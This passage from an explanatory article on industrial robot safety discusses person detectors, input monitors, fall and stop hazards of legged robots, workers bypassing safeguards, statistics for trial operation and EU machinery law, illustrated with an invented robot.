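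The same tension now seems to apply to the cameras. When the onboard functions are active, the forklift's own sensors can still protect a worker whom the cameras miss, but when those functions are muted, the worker loses both layers of protection. The confidence requirement makes sense for filtering out false alarms, but if it also applies to the report that a worker has entered, the system could reject a correct report about someone half hidden by a pallet. Discarding late reports raises the same problem, since a late warning may be the only one. A plant that builds on this design should require good evidence that the area is *empty* before muting anything, and treat a rejected or late report as if a person were present.

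The building cameras are still useful. If they are only allowed to slow or stop the hypothetical robot, and never to mute its scanner, the plant is no less safe when they miss a person than it was before it installed them. But the plant would lose some of the speed that makes the system attractive.

The state of certification is also a reason for caution. NVIDIA says the German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety *concept*. At the launch, TÜV Rheinland was still checking whether the computer and software were ready for certification. NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that checks whether customers have integrated its products correctly, but an outside body has to issue the final certificate. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for one early version of the camera application warn that some features are in alpha and should not be used in production. The launch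 material doesn't give rates for missed people or false alarms, the figures a plant would need most.

### Monitors that flag unfamiliar input

Halos also includes a monitor that watches the detector's input. Such monitors look for data unlike anything in the training set, which engineers call *out-of-distribution* input. A common method takes the list of numbers z that a network calculates from an image and measures how far it lies from the training images:

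s = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here μ is the average of z over the training images, and Σ describes how much the entries of z normally vary and how they vary together. The monitor raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold.

NVIDIA's monitor is supposed to catch blocked cameras, lost connections, image faults and changes such as dimming lights. When it raises an alarm, the system reactivates the robot's onboard safety functions until conditions recover. This is sensible because a false alarm only wastes time and the fallback doesn't depend on the images in doubt. However, Kim and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, count intervention triggered by uncertainty among the field's immature areas.

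The monitor's threshold involves the same trade-off as the detector's. Suppose the invented robot makes 1,000 crossings, and 10 of them contain something unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the unfamiliar crossings and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the ordinary ones catches 8, misses 2 and raises about 20 false alarms. A more sensitive setting might catch 9 but raise 50 false alarms. If each alarm stops the robot until somebody resets it, staff will soon reset it without looking.

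A more basic limit is that the monitor measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the detector has read it correctly. In good light, a kneeling worker in a grey jacket may produce numbers close to those of a grey tote, in which case the detector will miss the worker and the monitor will classify the image as ordinary. A new poster on the wall, on the other hand, can trigger the monitor even though the detector still finds everyone. A monitor is most useful for detecting gradual or obvious changes to the whole image, such as a dirty lens or a failed lamp, and it cannot replace tests with kneeling dummies.

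### Introduce the faults on purpose

The engineers can check the layers together by creating the errors themselves, in a cleared area with a dummy in the robot's path.

| Fault that the engineers introduce | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Add 1 m to every distance that the detector reports | Stop before contact, because of a larger margin or the scanner |
| Delay the detector's reports by one second | Reject the old reports and stop |
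| Cover one camera, then dim the lights | Raise an alarm and fall back on the scanner |
| Put a kneeling dummy behind the end of the rack with one arm showing | Stop, whether or not the detector finds the dummy |
| Send the filter full-speed commands towards the dummy in place of the policy's | Slow down and keep the set distance |
| Switch the detector off without telling the other layers | Stop at the separation distance |

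The last test is the most informative. If the robot stops, the detector only makes the work smoother, and missing a person leads at most to the robot approaching them unnecessarily. If the robot hits the dummy, the safety of everyone in the aisle depends on the detector's miss rate, and the plant needs far more evidence for that rate than a few thousand staged encounters can provide.

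## Find where stopping or separating no longer protects people

A robot can still endanger people after every safety layer has worked and it has stopped, which the calculations so far don't account for. Suppose the detector finds an assembler in the aisle, and the safety controller brakes the invented robot to a stop before she reaches it. If the robot needs power to stand, it can still fall on her, and if it stops in front of a fire exit, it can block people trying to escape.

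The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace health and safety, warns that a safeguard defeats its purpose if it creates a new hazard. Its examples are jagged edges and shear points, which an inspector can find by looking at the guard. A hazard that appears only when the safeguard acts is harder to find, because engineers have to trigger the safeguard in a cleared area and watch what happens.

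### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

An emergency stop on a fixed robot arm can cut the power and let brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot balances by constantly correcting its posture with its motors, so it topples without power. Michele Silva, of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

Suppose the invented robot also comes in a legged version, 1.8 m tall with the same mass and top speed. Both versions receive a stop command while moving at 1.5 m/s and take 0.3 seconds to respond. The wheeled one brakes to a stop 0.83 m from where it received the command. The legged one loses power and topples forwards like a rigid rod, with its feet fixed in place. Its head lands 2.25 m from where it received the command, about 0.7 seconds after it loses power. The table also includes a controlled stop, in which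 the legged robot keeps its power and slows at 1.5 m/s², half the rate of the wheeled one.

| | Wheeled, brakes applied | Legged, power cut | Legged, controlled stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to rest | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Furthest point reached | 0.83 m | 2.25 m | 1.20 m |
| Separation distance | 3.16 m | 4.90 m | 4.33 m |
| If the power fails afterwards | Stays where it is | Already on the floor | Can fall 1.8 m in any direction |

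The last row is the most important. Separation monitoring treats a stationary robot as safe to approach, but a legged robot that has stopped correctly can still fall on someone who walks up to it later. It needs 1.8 m of clear floor on every side, and most walkways in the Amazon studies were at most 1.8 m wide in total.

The fall is also fast. If a rigid robot of height H topples from standing still, its head passes height h at

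v = √(3g(H − h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.3 m, roughly the chest of a standing adult, that gives √(3 × 9.81 × 0.5), or about 3.8 m/s. The contact formula allowed 0.33 m/s. Only about a third of a toppling rod's mass counts at its tip, but that raises the limit to just 0.4 m/s or so. A real robot may buckle at the knees and land closer to its feet, which the plant shouldn't count on without a test.

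For that test, the engineers clear the area and cut the power while the robot is walking, turning and lifting a full tote. They also interrupt the radio link, since a lost signal may trigger the same stop. Then they mark the furthest point the robot or its load reached. Few plants will want to drop an expensive machine repeatedly, so a buyer can ask for the manufacturer's test records instead.

### Digit, from a remote switch to a robot that sits down

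Agility Robotics first relied on a remote emergency stop for its legged robot Digit, and later gave it an external safety controller, separate from the robot's hardware. The company recalls that if communication with the robot failed, the robot would fall, "creating new risks not previously accounted for". Stopping when the signal is lost makes sense for a machine that is safe when switched off. But in a fleet of ten legged robots that each lost the link once in 500 hours, a robot would fall every 50 hours on average.

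The company then moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop. This kind of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then removes the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Digit could now come to a controlled stop even if it lost communication. The controller's safety functions meet performance level d, according to the same article, and customers' staff got a handheld control to intervene.

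A controlled stop still needs a charged battery and working joints. Agility kept the barriers, which take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures alone would cover about 2,800 m².

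Digit 5, which the company presented on 15 September 2026, is its attempt to do without them. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, the robot watches for people, and when somebody comes too close, an independent safety controller makes it avoid them, stop or sit down. The robot also signals its movements visually and with sound.

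Sitting is a good answer to the fall, because a seated robot has less far to drop and a smaller circle to drop in. It takes time, though. Suppose the legged version of the invented robot needs two seconds to sit after its controlled stop. To be seated before a walking person arrives, it must react at

1.6 × (1.3 + 2) + 1.20 + 0.85 + 0.20 ≈ 7.5 m.

That is impossible at the end of the rack, where it can see only 2 m. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* lists Digit 5 at 129 kg and 1.81 m tall, so a fall before it has sat down would reach about as far as in the example, but with more mass.

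Most of what outsiders know about these functions comes from the company. Agility says that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent field evaluation on a customer's production line, and that Digit 5 builds on this milestone. But the earlier models worked behind barriers, so the evaluation is not evidence about a robot working among people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this but not how often it succeeds. NVIDIA also praises the design, but it is not independent because it supplies the computer. Claims Journal, which carried Bloomberg's report, says that legged humanoids are still less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines.

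Agility's statements should also be read with their dates in mind. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, speaking for the company, said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company claimed to have solved the problem, although the robot that would show it was not due until the end of the following year. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit 5 was still in development in November 2026, and techAU expects early access in the first half of 2027. The robot is expected to carry the European CE mark but does not have it yet. Before removing a barrier, a buyer should ask how often the robot falls while sitting down, and what happens to a 22.7 kg load, its rated maximum, when it falls.

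### Legs that fold and bases that stay upright

The German company Neura Robotics takes a different approach with its 80 kg humanoid. If a knee stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, founder David Reger told Mint, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". This would shrink the area people have to stay out of, and it could work when the robot has no time to sit. But it would not protect an assembler kneeling at the robot's feet, and a knee that jams straight instead of going limp may not fold at all. Engineers can test this by disabling one joint at a time and measuring where the robot lands.

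Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, builds robots with long arms on a wheeled base instead of legs. The base holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall."

That depends on the load and the brakes. When a wheeled robot brakes, its rear wheels start to lift if the deceleration exceeds

a = g × b / h,

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. Suppose the invented robot's own centre of mass is 0.6 m up and 0.3 m behind the front wheels, and it holds a 20 kg tote half a metre ahead of that point. With the tote at a height of 0.8 m, the limit is about 3.4 m/s², and the robot can use its full braking of 3 m/s². With the tote at 2 m, the limit falls to about 2.6 m/s², so the stop that protects a pedestrian could start to tip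 the robot towards her.

A simple remedy is to have the safety controller limit the robot's speed until its arms are down. Braking more gently would also prevent tipping, but then the plant would have to recalculate every separation distance. Even with this flaw, the wheeled version is much easier to justify, because it can brake hard with a low load and then stay in place without power.

### What ISO 25785-1 will cover

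No published ISO standard deals with industrial robots that can fall over when they lose power. According to the proposal for one, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industry. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around. For the base of the wheeled version, ISO 3691-4 is the obvious standard to consult.

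ISO 25785-1 will apply to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". By ISO's definition, these robots need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They include two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. The standard will cover their use in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, including misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by hand, and the dangers of loads such as molten metal. The legged version of the invented robot would be covered, but the wheeled version probably would not.

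In mid-2026 the text was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting on it. A wider round of comments and votes comes next, then final approval. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Mint likewise gives mid-2028 as the expected date. Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integration, the work of fitting a robot into a particular plant, so an integrator could have a certified robot but no matching standard for installing it.

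Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technology. A robot could then sit, fold or use another solution, but this approach works only if someone can measure the outcomes. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that a group of more than 60 people called for stability metrics, test methods and standards for how robots respond to a fall. Without agreed tests, buyers can't compare different manufacturers' claims that their robots are stable.

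A manufacturer could run good fall tests before the new standards are ratified, so Oitzman overstates what a standard does in arguing that companies will not be able to deploy humanoids safely in collaboration with people until then. But if Digit 5 and ISO 25785-1 both keep to their schedules, the first customers will get the robot about a year before the standard and will have to judge such tests for themselves. Agility, which makes Digit, is also helping to write the standard.

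### A halted arm can drop its load or keep pressing

A stop can also make the robot drop what it is carrying. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, a stop that cuts the power releases the tote. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s with the tote 1.2 m above the floor. The robot brakes in 0.38 m, but the tote falls for about half a second and travels 0.74 m forwards, so it could hit somebody kneeling just beyond the robot's stopping point.

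A gripper that closes by spring keeps holding the tote when the power fails, but it also keeps holding a person's trapped finger. The plant can avoid having to choose between dropping the tote and trapping someone by supporting the tote from below on a ledge, so that the gripper's fingers only steady it and can be weak. Engineers can test this by cutting the power and any compressed air while the robot holds the heaviest tote at the greatest height. They should then leave the robot standing for a while, because some grippers lose their hold slowly.

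Braking a robot arm creates a similar conflict, because locking the joints stops the arm from sagging onto somebody underneath but also holds it against somebody it has already hit. A force of 280 N, the limit for the first half-second of contact with the chest, compresses the chest by about 11 mm. If the arm locks there, the force stays at twice the 140 N limit for longer contact. The arm has to back off by almost 6 mm to meet that limit and by about 11 mm to stop pressing altogether.

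A short automatic retreat after contact solves much of the problem of a stopped arm pinning someone, provided the arm can't squeeze a second person behind it. When the power is off, colleagues need a brake release they can reach and operate by hand. In Michigan, the operator's colleagues could not free him with the robot's own control, so it is worth testing both the arm and the people who would have to free someone from it. Engineers can press the arm against a force gauge, trigger the stop, and read the force after half a second and again after a minute. They can then time someone from the night shift freeing a dummy from the arm.

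### When the task needs contact

Even for a robot that is barely moving, the separation formula gave a minimum distance of 1.53 m, which is too far away for anyone to take a tote from it. If the invented robot has to hand totes to assemblers, separation monitoring must be off or much reduced when their hands are closest to the gripper, leaving only force limiting to protect them.

A protective stop can make a handover more dangerous. Suppose a robot is handing a tote to an assembler, and she has taken half the weight when her elbow enters a detection zone. The robot stops with its fingers closed. She pulls harder, and when the fingers slip or somebody resets the robot, she suddenly bears the full weight.

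The best remedy is to remove the contact. In the cell, the robot put totes on a shelf, and in the Siemens trial in Erlangen, people collected them from a conveyor. Both methods work in an aisle. If the plant still uses direct handovers, the base and arms should be still before anyone reaches in, and the fingers should be able to open during a stop once the person is holding the tote's full weight. The engineers can first test this with a mechanical puller that tugs early, late and sideways, while they trigger stops at random moments. If the forces are low enough, volunteers can then try it with empty totes.

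Manufacturers' vocabulary can mislead a buyer about how closely people can work with a robot. In Tech Briefs, Wise distinguishes collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same piece at the same time, from cooperative safety. Agility Robotics defines cooperative safety as working in the same space "at a safe distance" and claims only that for Digit 5, so a plant that wants handovers can't rely on the claim.

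### A stopped robot in the wrong place

Suppose the invented robot is 0.7 m wide and has stopped in the middle of a 1.8 m walkway, leaving 55 cm on either side. Then the fire alarm sounds, and 60 people come through, one every two seconds. For two minutes, someone is always within 3.16 m of the robot, so the safeguard keeps it stopped where it obstructs them most.

People would have to move the robot themselves. With its brakes on and a friction coefficient of 0.6, sliding the 100 kg robot takes a push of about 590 N, which is more than most people can manage. With the brakes released, it might roll with a push of 20 N. A brake release lever that anybody can find is therefore a useful safety device on a level floor, but on a ramp it would create a hazard because the robot could roll away. Releasing the brakes wouldn't help with a legged robot that has sat down in a doorway, because it can't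 roll.

The plant should also prevent the robot from waiting in such places. It can mark doorways and narrow stretches that the robot may enter only when the way out is clear, and provide bays for the robot to drive to when the alarm sounds, if nobody is near it yet. Somebody may still step in front of the robot and make it stop halfway. To check how much room people would have to get past, the engineers stop the robot at about twenty points along its route and measure the remaining width. An evacuation drill with the robot switched off at the worst point will reveal problems that these measurements miss.

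Forklifts need a separate measurement. The example forklift needs 4.1 m to stop, so a robot standing less than 4.1 m beyond a blind corner comes into view too late for the driver to stop. The driver may hit the robot or swerve around it and hit someone. If the robot can't avoid that stretch, its stop signal should also turn on a red light or lower a barrier for the forklifts. A mirror on the corner is cheaper but works only if the driver looks at it.

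### Needless stops and bypassed safeguards

The unfamiliar-image monitor in an earlier example raised about 20 false alarms in 1,000 crossings. At 78 round trips an hour, with two crossings each, it would stop the robot unnecessarily about 25 times in an eight-hour shift. If each reset takes a minute, workers lose 25 minutes a shift, which they could recover by taping over the sensor.

People defeat machine safeguards on a large scale. For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the German accident insurers' research institute surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of the machines in the companies they knew, temporarily for a particular job on 17.2 per cent and permanently on 10 per cent. Permanent defeat is worse because it endangers people who don't know about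 it.

These figures are estimates from people who chose to take part, and they concern machines in general, not robots with learned policies. An earlier study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), questioned nearly 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that protective devices were manipulated on 37 per cent or more of stationary machines. The fall to 27.2 per cent may be real, since 57 per cent of the later respondents thought the practice had declined over ten years, but the two surveys questioned different kinds of respondents.

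The harm is harder to count because German accident statistics don't record bypassing as a cause. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing. That figure is probably based on an estimate like the one in DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), which reports that, in experts' opinion, bypassing causes more than a quarter of accidents at machines. A quarter of the survey's respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing in a company they worked for or supervised.

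People defeat safeguards mostly for practical reasons. 63 per cent of respondents said it happens most often during troubleshooting and clearing faults, ahead of setting up (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent). KAN (2012), a German body that deals with safety standards, explains that many machines have no safe operating mode for such work. Even where one exists, people bypass the safeguard if it blocks their view or slows them down. None of these sources measured needless stops separately, so the claim that false alarms lead people to tape over sensors is an inference from the general pattern, though a fairly safe one.

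Only 15 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, compared with 45 per cent for movable guards. DGUV attributes the lower figure to such devices getting in the way less. The invented robot's scanner gets in the way all day in a busy aisle, so the plant shouldn't expect that figure to apply to it.

A supervisor who praises a shift's output and ignores bypassed safeguards is making a decision about safety. Where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Part of that difference may be because people who know of one tolerated case also know of more cases in general.

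To find the problem early, the plant should log the cause of every stop for a month and count how many stops protected somebody. It should also check the sensors, reset buttons and brake levers during the night shift for tape, wedges and cable ties used to bypass them. A more formal method is to score the incentives to bypass each safeguard, using criteria based on ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends that experienced safety practitioners who know the machines do the scoring and involve the workers, who know which stop annoys them most.

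The remedy is to remove the reason people bypass safeguards. The robot can slow down for distant pedestrians instead of stopping, and a slow mode can let staff see what they are doing as they clear a dropped tote. In the German survey, 72 per cent of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery. These would reduce needless stops but can also miss people, so the plant would have to weigh that risk against the risk of staff bypassing the safeguards.

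### The case for slow, weak robots

Brad Porter, who runs the California robot firm Cobot, thinks people should keep these risks in perspective. His company's wheeled robots, which push carts in hospitals or sort parts, move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space," he told Mint.

He is right about several of the hazards above. A wheeled base prevents most falls, and a weak arm can't pin anyone hard. If the invented robot's two arms together could exert no more than 140 N, they could never exceed the long-term limit for a chest, whatever the policy commanded. This protection doesn't depend on detecting anyone, so it would still work if someone had taped over the scanner.

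The same 140 N lifts about 14 kg, less whatever the arms themselves weigh. Digit 5's rated load of 22.7 kg needs about 223 N. Walking speed is also far too fast for contact. The contact formula allows a lighter robot only slightly more speed, and such a robot also carries less:

| Invented robot | Permitted speed | Round trips per hour | Load per trip | Moved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg, behind a fence | 1.5 m/s | 78 | 15 kg | 1,170 kg |
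| 100 kg, force limiting | 0.33 m/s | 35 | 15 kg | 525 kg |
| 30 kg, force limiting | 0.43 m/s | 42 | 5 kg | 210 kg |

The plant would need almost six of the light robots to replace one behind a fence, which would put more machines in the aisle. This matters little for sorting small parts, where a weak robot is probably the best choice. For moving full totes to an assembly line, the plant will want the stronger robot, and will then have to deal with the falls, the pinning and the dropped loads.

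Noble Machines, another California company, argues the opposite, that a strong humanoid improves safety by taking over work near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. That works best when nobody has to stand beside the robot. Humanoid makers also told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. But few humanoids work in factories, and many of those are behind barriers, so that record is little reassurance to someone deciding whether to let one work in an aisle that people use.

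## Decide how much trial operation is enough and who may release the robot

A robot may have never hurt anyone because it is safe, or because it has not run for long. Before the plant opens the aisle to the hypothetical robot, it has to decide how many hours of trial operation it needs, what to record during them, and who can approve the end of the trial. Statistics can help set the number of hours, though that number is discouragingly high.

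### The rule of three

Suppose serious injuries happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / N ≈ 3 / N.

This is the *rule of three*. After N hours without an event, 3/N is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of N hours without an event would be less than 1 in 20. A clean period therefore cannot rule out a rate that would cause an average of three injuries in another period of the same length.

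The invented robot works 15 eight-hour shifts a week, or 120 hours. Four weeks without a serious injury give 480 hours of operation and an upper bound on the serious injury rate of one every 160 hours, which no manager would accept. A year without a serious injury gives 6,240 hours and an upper bound of one every 2,080 hours, or about one every four months.

The formula assumes that the robot, the aisle and the people stay the same, and that staff report every injury. If they reported only half, the bound would double to 6/N. The plant also has to set the length of the trial beforehand. If a manager restarts the trial after each accident on the grounds that the cause has been fixed, almost any robot will eventually complete it without an accident.

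### Digit's 65,000 hours

Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit has one of the few published operating records. The Russian-language technology site Infocity reports that Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in warehouses and factories across North America, including permanent commercial work at a GXO warehouse in Atlanta since 2024. Nine robots working 20 hours a day would log about that many hours in a year.

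Infocity gives no injury count. If there were no serious injuries, the upper bound is

3 / 65,000 ≈ 4.6 in 100,000 hours.

At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day, or 730,000 hours a year in total, would seriously injure about 34 people a year. Nothing suggests that Digit is that dangerous, but its record is too short to rule that out.

The bound also applies only to work behind barriers, where Agility Robotics keeps every deployed Digit. For an open aisle, the relevant hours are those that people spent within the robot's reach. If those were 1 in 100, the record contains 650 of them, and their bound is one serious injury every 217 hours. Digit 5 is a different machine with new safety functions, so the older robots' hours are weak evidence about it.

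How long would it take to show that serious injuries happen at most once in a million hours? By the rule of three, 3 million clean hours. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports that Agility is aiming for more than 20 working hours a day. At 20 hours, 100 robots would need

3,000,000 / (100 × 20) = 1,500 days,

or a little over four years.

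| Operation without a serious injury | Hours | Highest rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented robot, four weeks | 480 | One per 160 hours |
| Invented robot, one year | 6,240 | One per 2,080 hours |
| Digit's reported total, behind barriers | 65,000 | One per 21,700 hours |
| 100 robots, 1,500 days at 20 hours a day | 3,000,000 | One per 1,000,000 hours |

Even a good robot could fail this test. A robot that averages exactly one injury per million hours has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without one, and a robot ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. After a single injury, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the fleet would need roughly 2,370 days instead of 1,500.

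A single plant therefore cannot show through trial operation that serious injuries are rare. It has to rely mainly on safeguards whose performance it can measure directly, such as the brakes, and use the trial to look for events that happen more often than injuries.

### Kinds of trouble that have not happened yet

Staff will step in many times during a trial, to free a stuck tote, reset a stop or push the robot out of a doorway. A log of these interventions can show how much of the trouble is still new. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before at

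n₁ / n,

where n is the number of events in the log and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If the plant has logged 400 interventions, and 8 kinds appear only once, about 8/400, or 2 per cent, of the next ones will be new.

This works because, for a record picked at random from the 400, the chance that its kind appears nowhere in the other 399 is exactly 8 in 400. The chance that the next intervention is of a new kind is nearly the same, provided it comes from the same mix of situations.

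If the 400 interventions took four weeks, the plant should expect about two new kinds in the following week. That is a good reason to keep the aisle closed for now, or at least to read the eight records of kinds seen only once closely before opening it. The estimate is rough. If five other kinds had appeared exactly twice, the usual error formula would give a range of about 0 to 4 per cent for the true share of interventions that are of new kinds.

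The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the log, so they should settle the categories before they start counting. If they file every intervention under "robot stopped", no later intervention will count as new, but treating each tote and each minute as a separate kind would make every intervention count as new. Bursts of interventions from a single cause also distort the estimate. If one faulty lamp produced 150 of the 400 interventions, those are closer to one event than to 150, and leaving them out raises the estimate to 8/250, or 3.2 per cent.

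The estimate measures how often new kinds of trouble will turn up, not how many kinds exist or how bad they are. The missing 2 per cent could be one fairly common nuisance or a hundred rare hazards, any of which might kill somebody. The log also omits hazards that nobody noticed, such as a robot passing close behind a person, because they led to no intervention.

The plant can estimate how many hazards it has missed by comparing the lists from its earlier searches. Suppose STPA found 20 hazards, the maintenance interviews found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The interviews found half of the hazards that STPA found. If they also found half of all the others, there are 30 hazards in total (20 × 15 / 10). The plant knows 25 of these, so 5 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes the searches are independent, but some hazards are hard to find by any method.

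### What an update does to the evidence

Both calculations assume that future operation will resemble past operation. A new policy breaks that assumption because the hours were recorded under the old one. A new layout breaks it too, even if the policy stays the same. If the plant moves the rack by a metre, the robot may see a pedestrian later than before.

Strictly, each update resets N to zero. If the fleet of 100 gets a new policy every 30 days, no version runs for more than 60,000 hours in total. The bound for any one version then can't fall below 5 in 100,000 hours, even if the fleet runs for ten years without an injury.

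An update should invalidate only the evidence it affects, so correcting a spelling mistake on the robot's display should not erase a year of evidence. If an update changes only the policy, the measured stopping distances remain valid, but the intervention log and the record of how people cross in front of the robot do not, because both depend on how the robot behaves.

Engineers can estimate how much a new policy differs from the old one by feeding it recorded sensor readings and comparing the two policies' commands. If the commands agree on 99.9 per cent of the readings, the remaining 0.1 per cent show where to test first. But the comparison is valid only up to the first disagreement in each recording, because after that the new policy would have moved the robot differently and the sensor readings would have changed.

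### A release in four stages

The plant can't prove safety before people enter the aisle, so it should let them in gradually and remain able to restrict access again. The thresholds below are examples for the invented robot, not values from a standard.

| Stage | People and speed | Conditions for entering | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced | Nobody in the aisle while the robot moves; full speed | Written risk assessment; stopping distances measured on dry and damp floor | Stay here until the cause of each failure is known |
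| Supervised | Briefed staff on foot, no forklifts; 0.5 m/s; a supervisor holds a stop button | 480 hours behind the fence; the robot stops for every dummy, even with the AI detector switched off | Any unplanned contact, or any protective stop that fails |
| Limited hours | Everyone on one quiet shift, no deliveries; full speed | Four weeks under supervision; a remedy for each dangerous kind of intervention | As above, or more near misses than the set limit |
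| Open | Everyone, forklifts included, at all hours | Crossing gaps have stopped shrinking; few new kinds of intervention; evacuation drill passed | As above, or any change to the policy, layout or traffic |

The speed cap in the supervised stage allows the supervisor to stop the robot in time. At 0.5 m/s, a supervisor who reacts in one second can stop the robot within about 0.7 m. At full speed, the robot would travel about 2.3 m before stopping, which is too far to protect somebody who steps out from behind the rack.

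The limited-hours stage has to last long enough, perhaps three months, for people to get used to the robot and start cutting in front of it. Shifts without deliveries provide no evidence of how the robot behaves around forklifts, so the plant should bring back the supervisor and the speed cap for the first weeks with forklifts in the aisle.

Near misses happen often enough to count if the plant defines them by something sensors can measure. For the invented robot, a near miss could be any moment when a person is within 0.5 m of the moving base. Each record should include the time, policy version, load, floor condition, the person's posture and whether a safeguard triggered. Staff should also be able to report near misses without risking blame. If their reports nearly stop while the scanner detects as many close approaches as before, the aisle is no safer and staff are leaving near misses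 unreported.

The number of near misses that triggers a step back should allow for chance variation. Suppose the open aisle settles at two near misses per 100 hours. A 100-hour period would then contain six or more about 1.7 per cent of the time, so a plant that steps back whenever it counts six would have about one false alarm a year. If the true rate triples, each 100-hour period has a 55 per cent chance of triggering the step back, so the plant would probably notice within two weeks.

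The plant can't calculate the rate of serious injuries from this record, because that rate equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the share that end in serious injury, and nobody knows that share for a robot with a learned policy. At two near misses per 100 hours, a share of 1 in 1,000 would mean one serious injury every 50,000 hours on average, and a share of 1 in 100 would mean one every 5,000 hours.

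Going back also has to be practical. If the plant has scrapped the fence panels and reassigned the people who used to carry totes, staff will be under strong pressure to explain away each warning. Keeping both available for the first year costs money, but without them the plant can't carry out the actions in the right-hand column of the table.

Agility Robotics describes a similar progression across markets. It began with factories and warehouses. It wants to move next to areas where trained staff work, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, and only later to shop counters and homes. The company expects to need more evidence at each step. It also says each step opens a much larger market, which gives it an incentive to move early.

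### What European law asks of the manufacturer

In the European Union, the main law is the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation sets the health and safety rules a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service, and that it covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity as well as moving parts.

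A robot with a camera system that detects people could also have fallen under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its maker might have had to prove conformity twice. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines.

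The requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI rules that reflect those of the AI Act, including the ones on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

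That leaves more than 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without its AI-specific part, though its general safety requirements hold throughout. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity in the meantime, but the Omnibus gives the delay of such standards as a reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing in May before the text was final, advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology as well to avoid liability. On that advice, a manufacturer that followed an old standard but ignored published evidence about how detectors miss people could be in a weak legal position after an accident.

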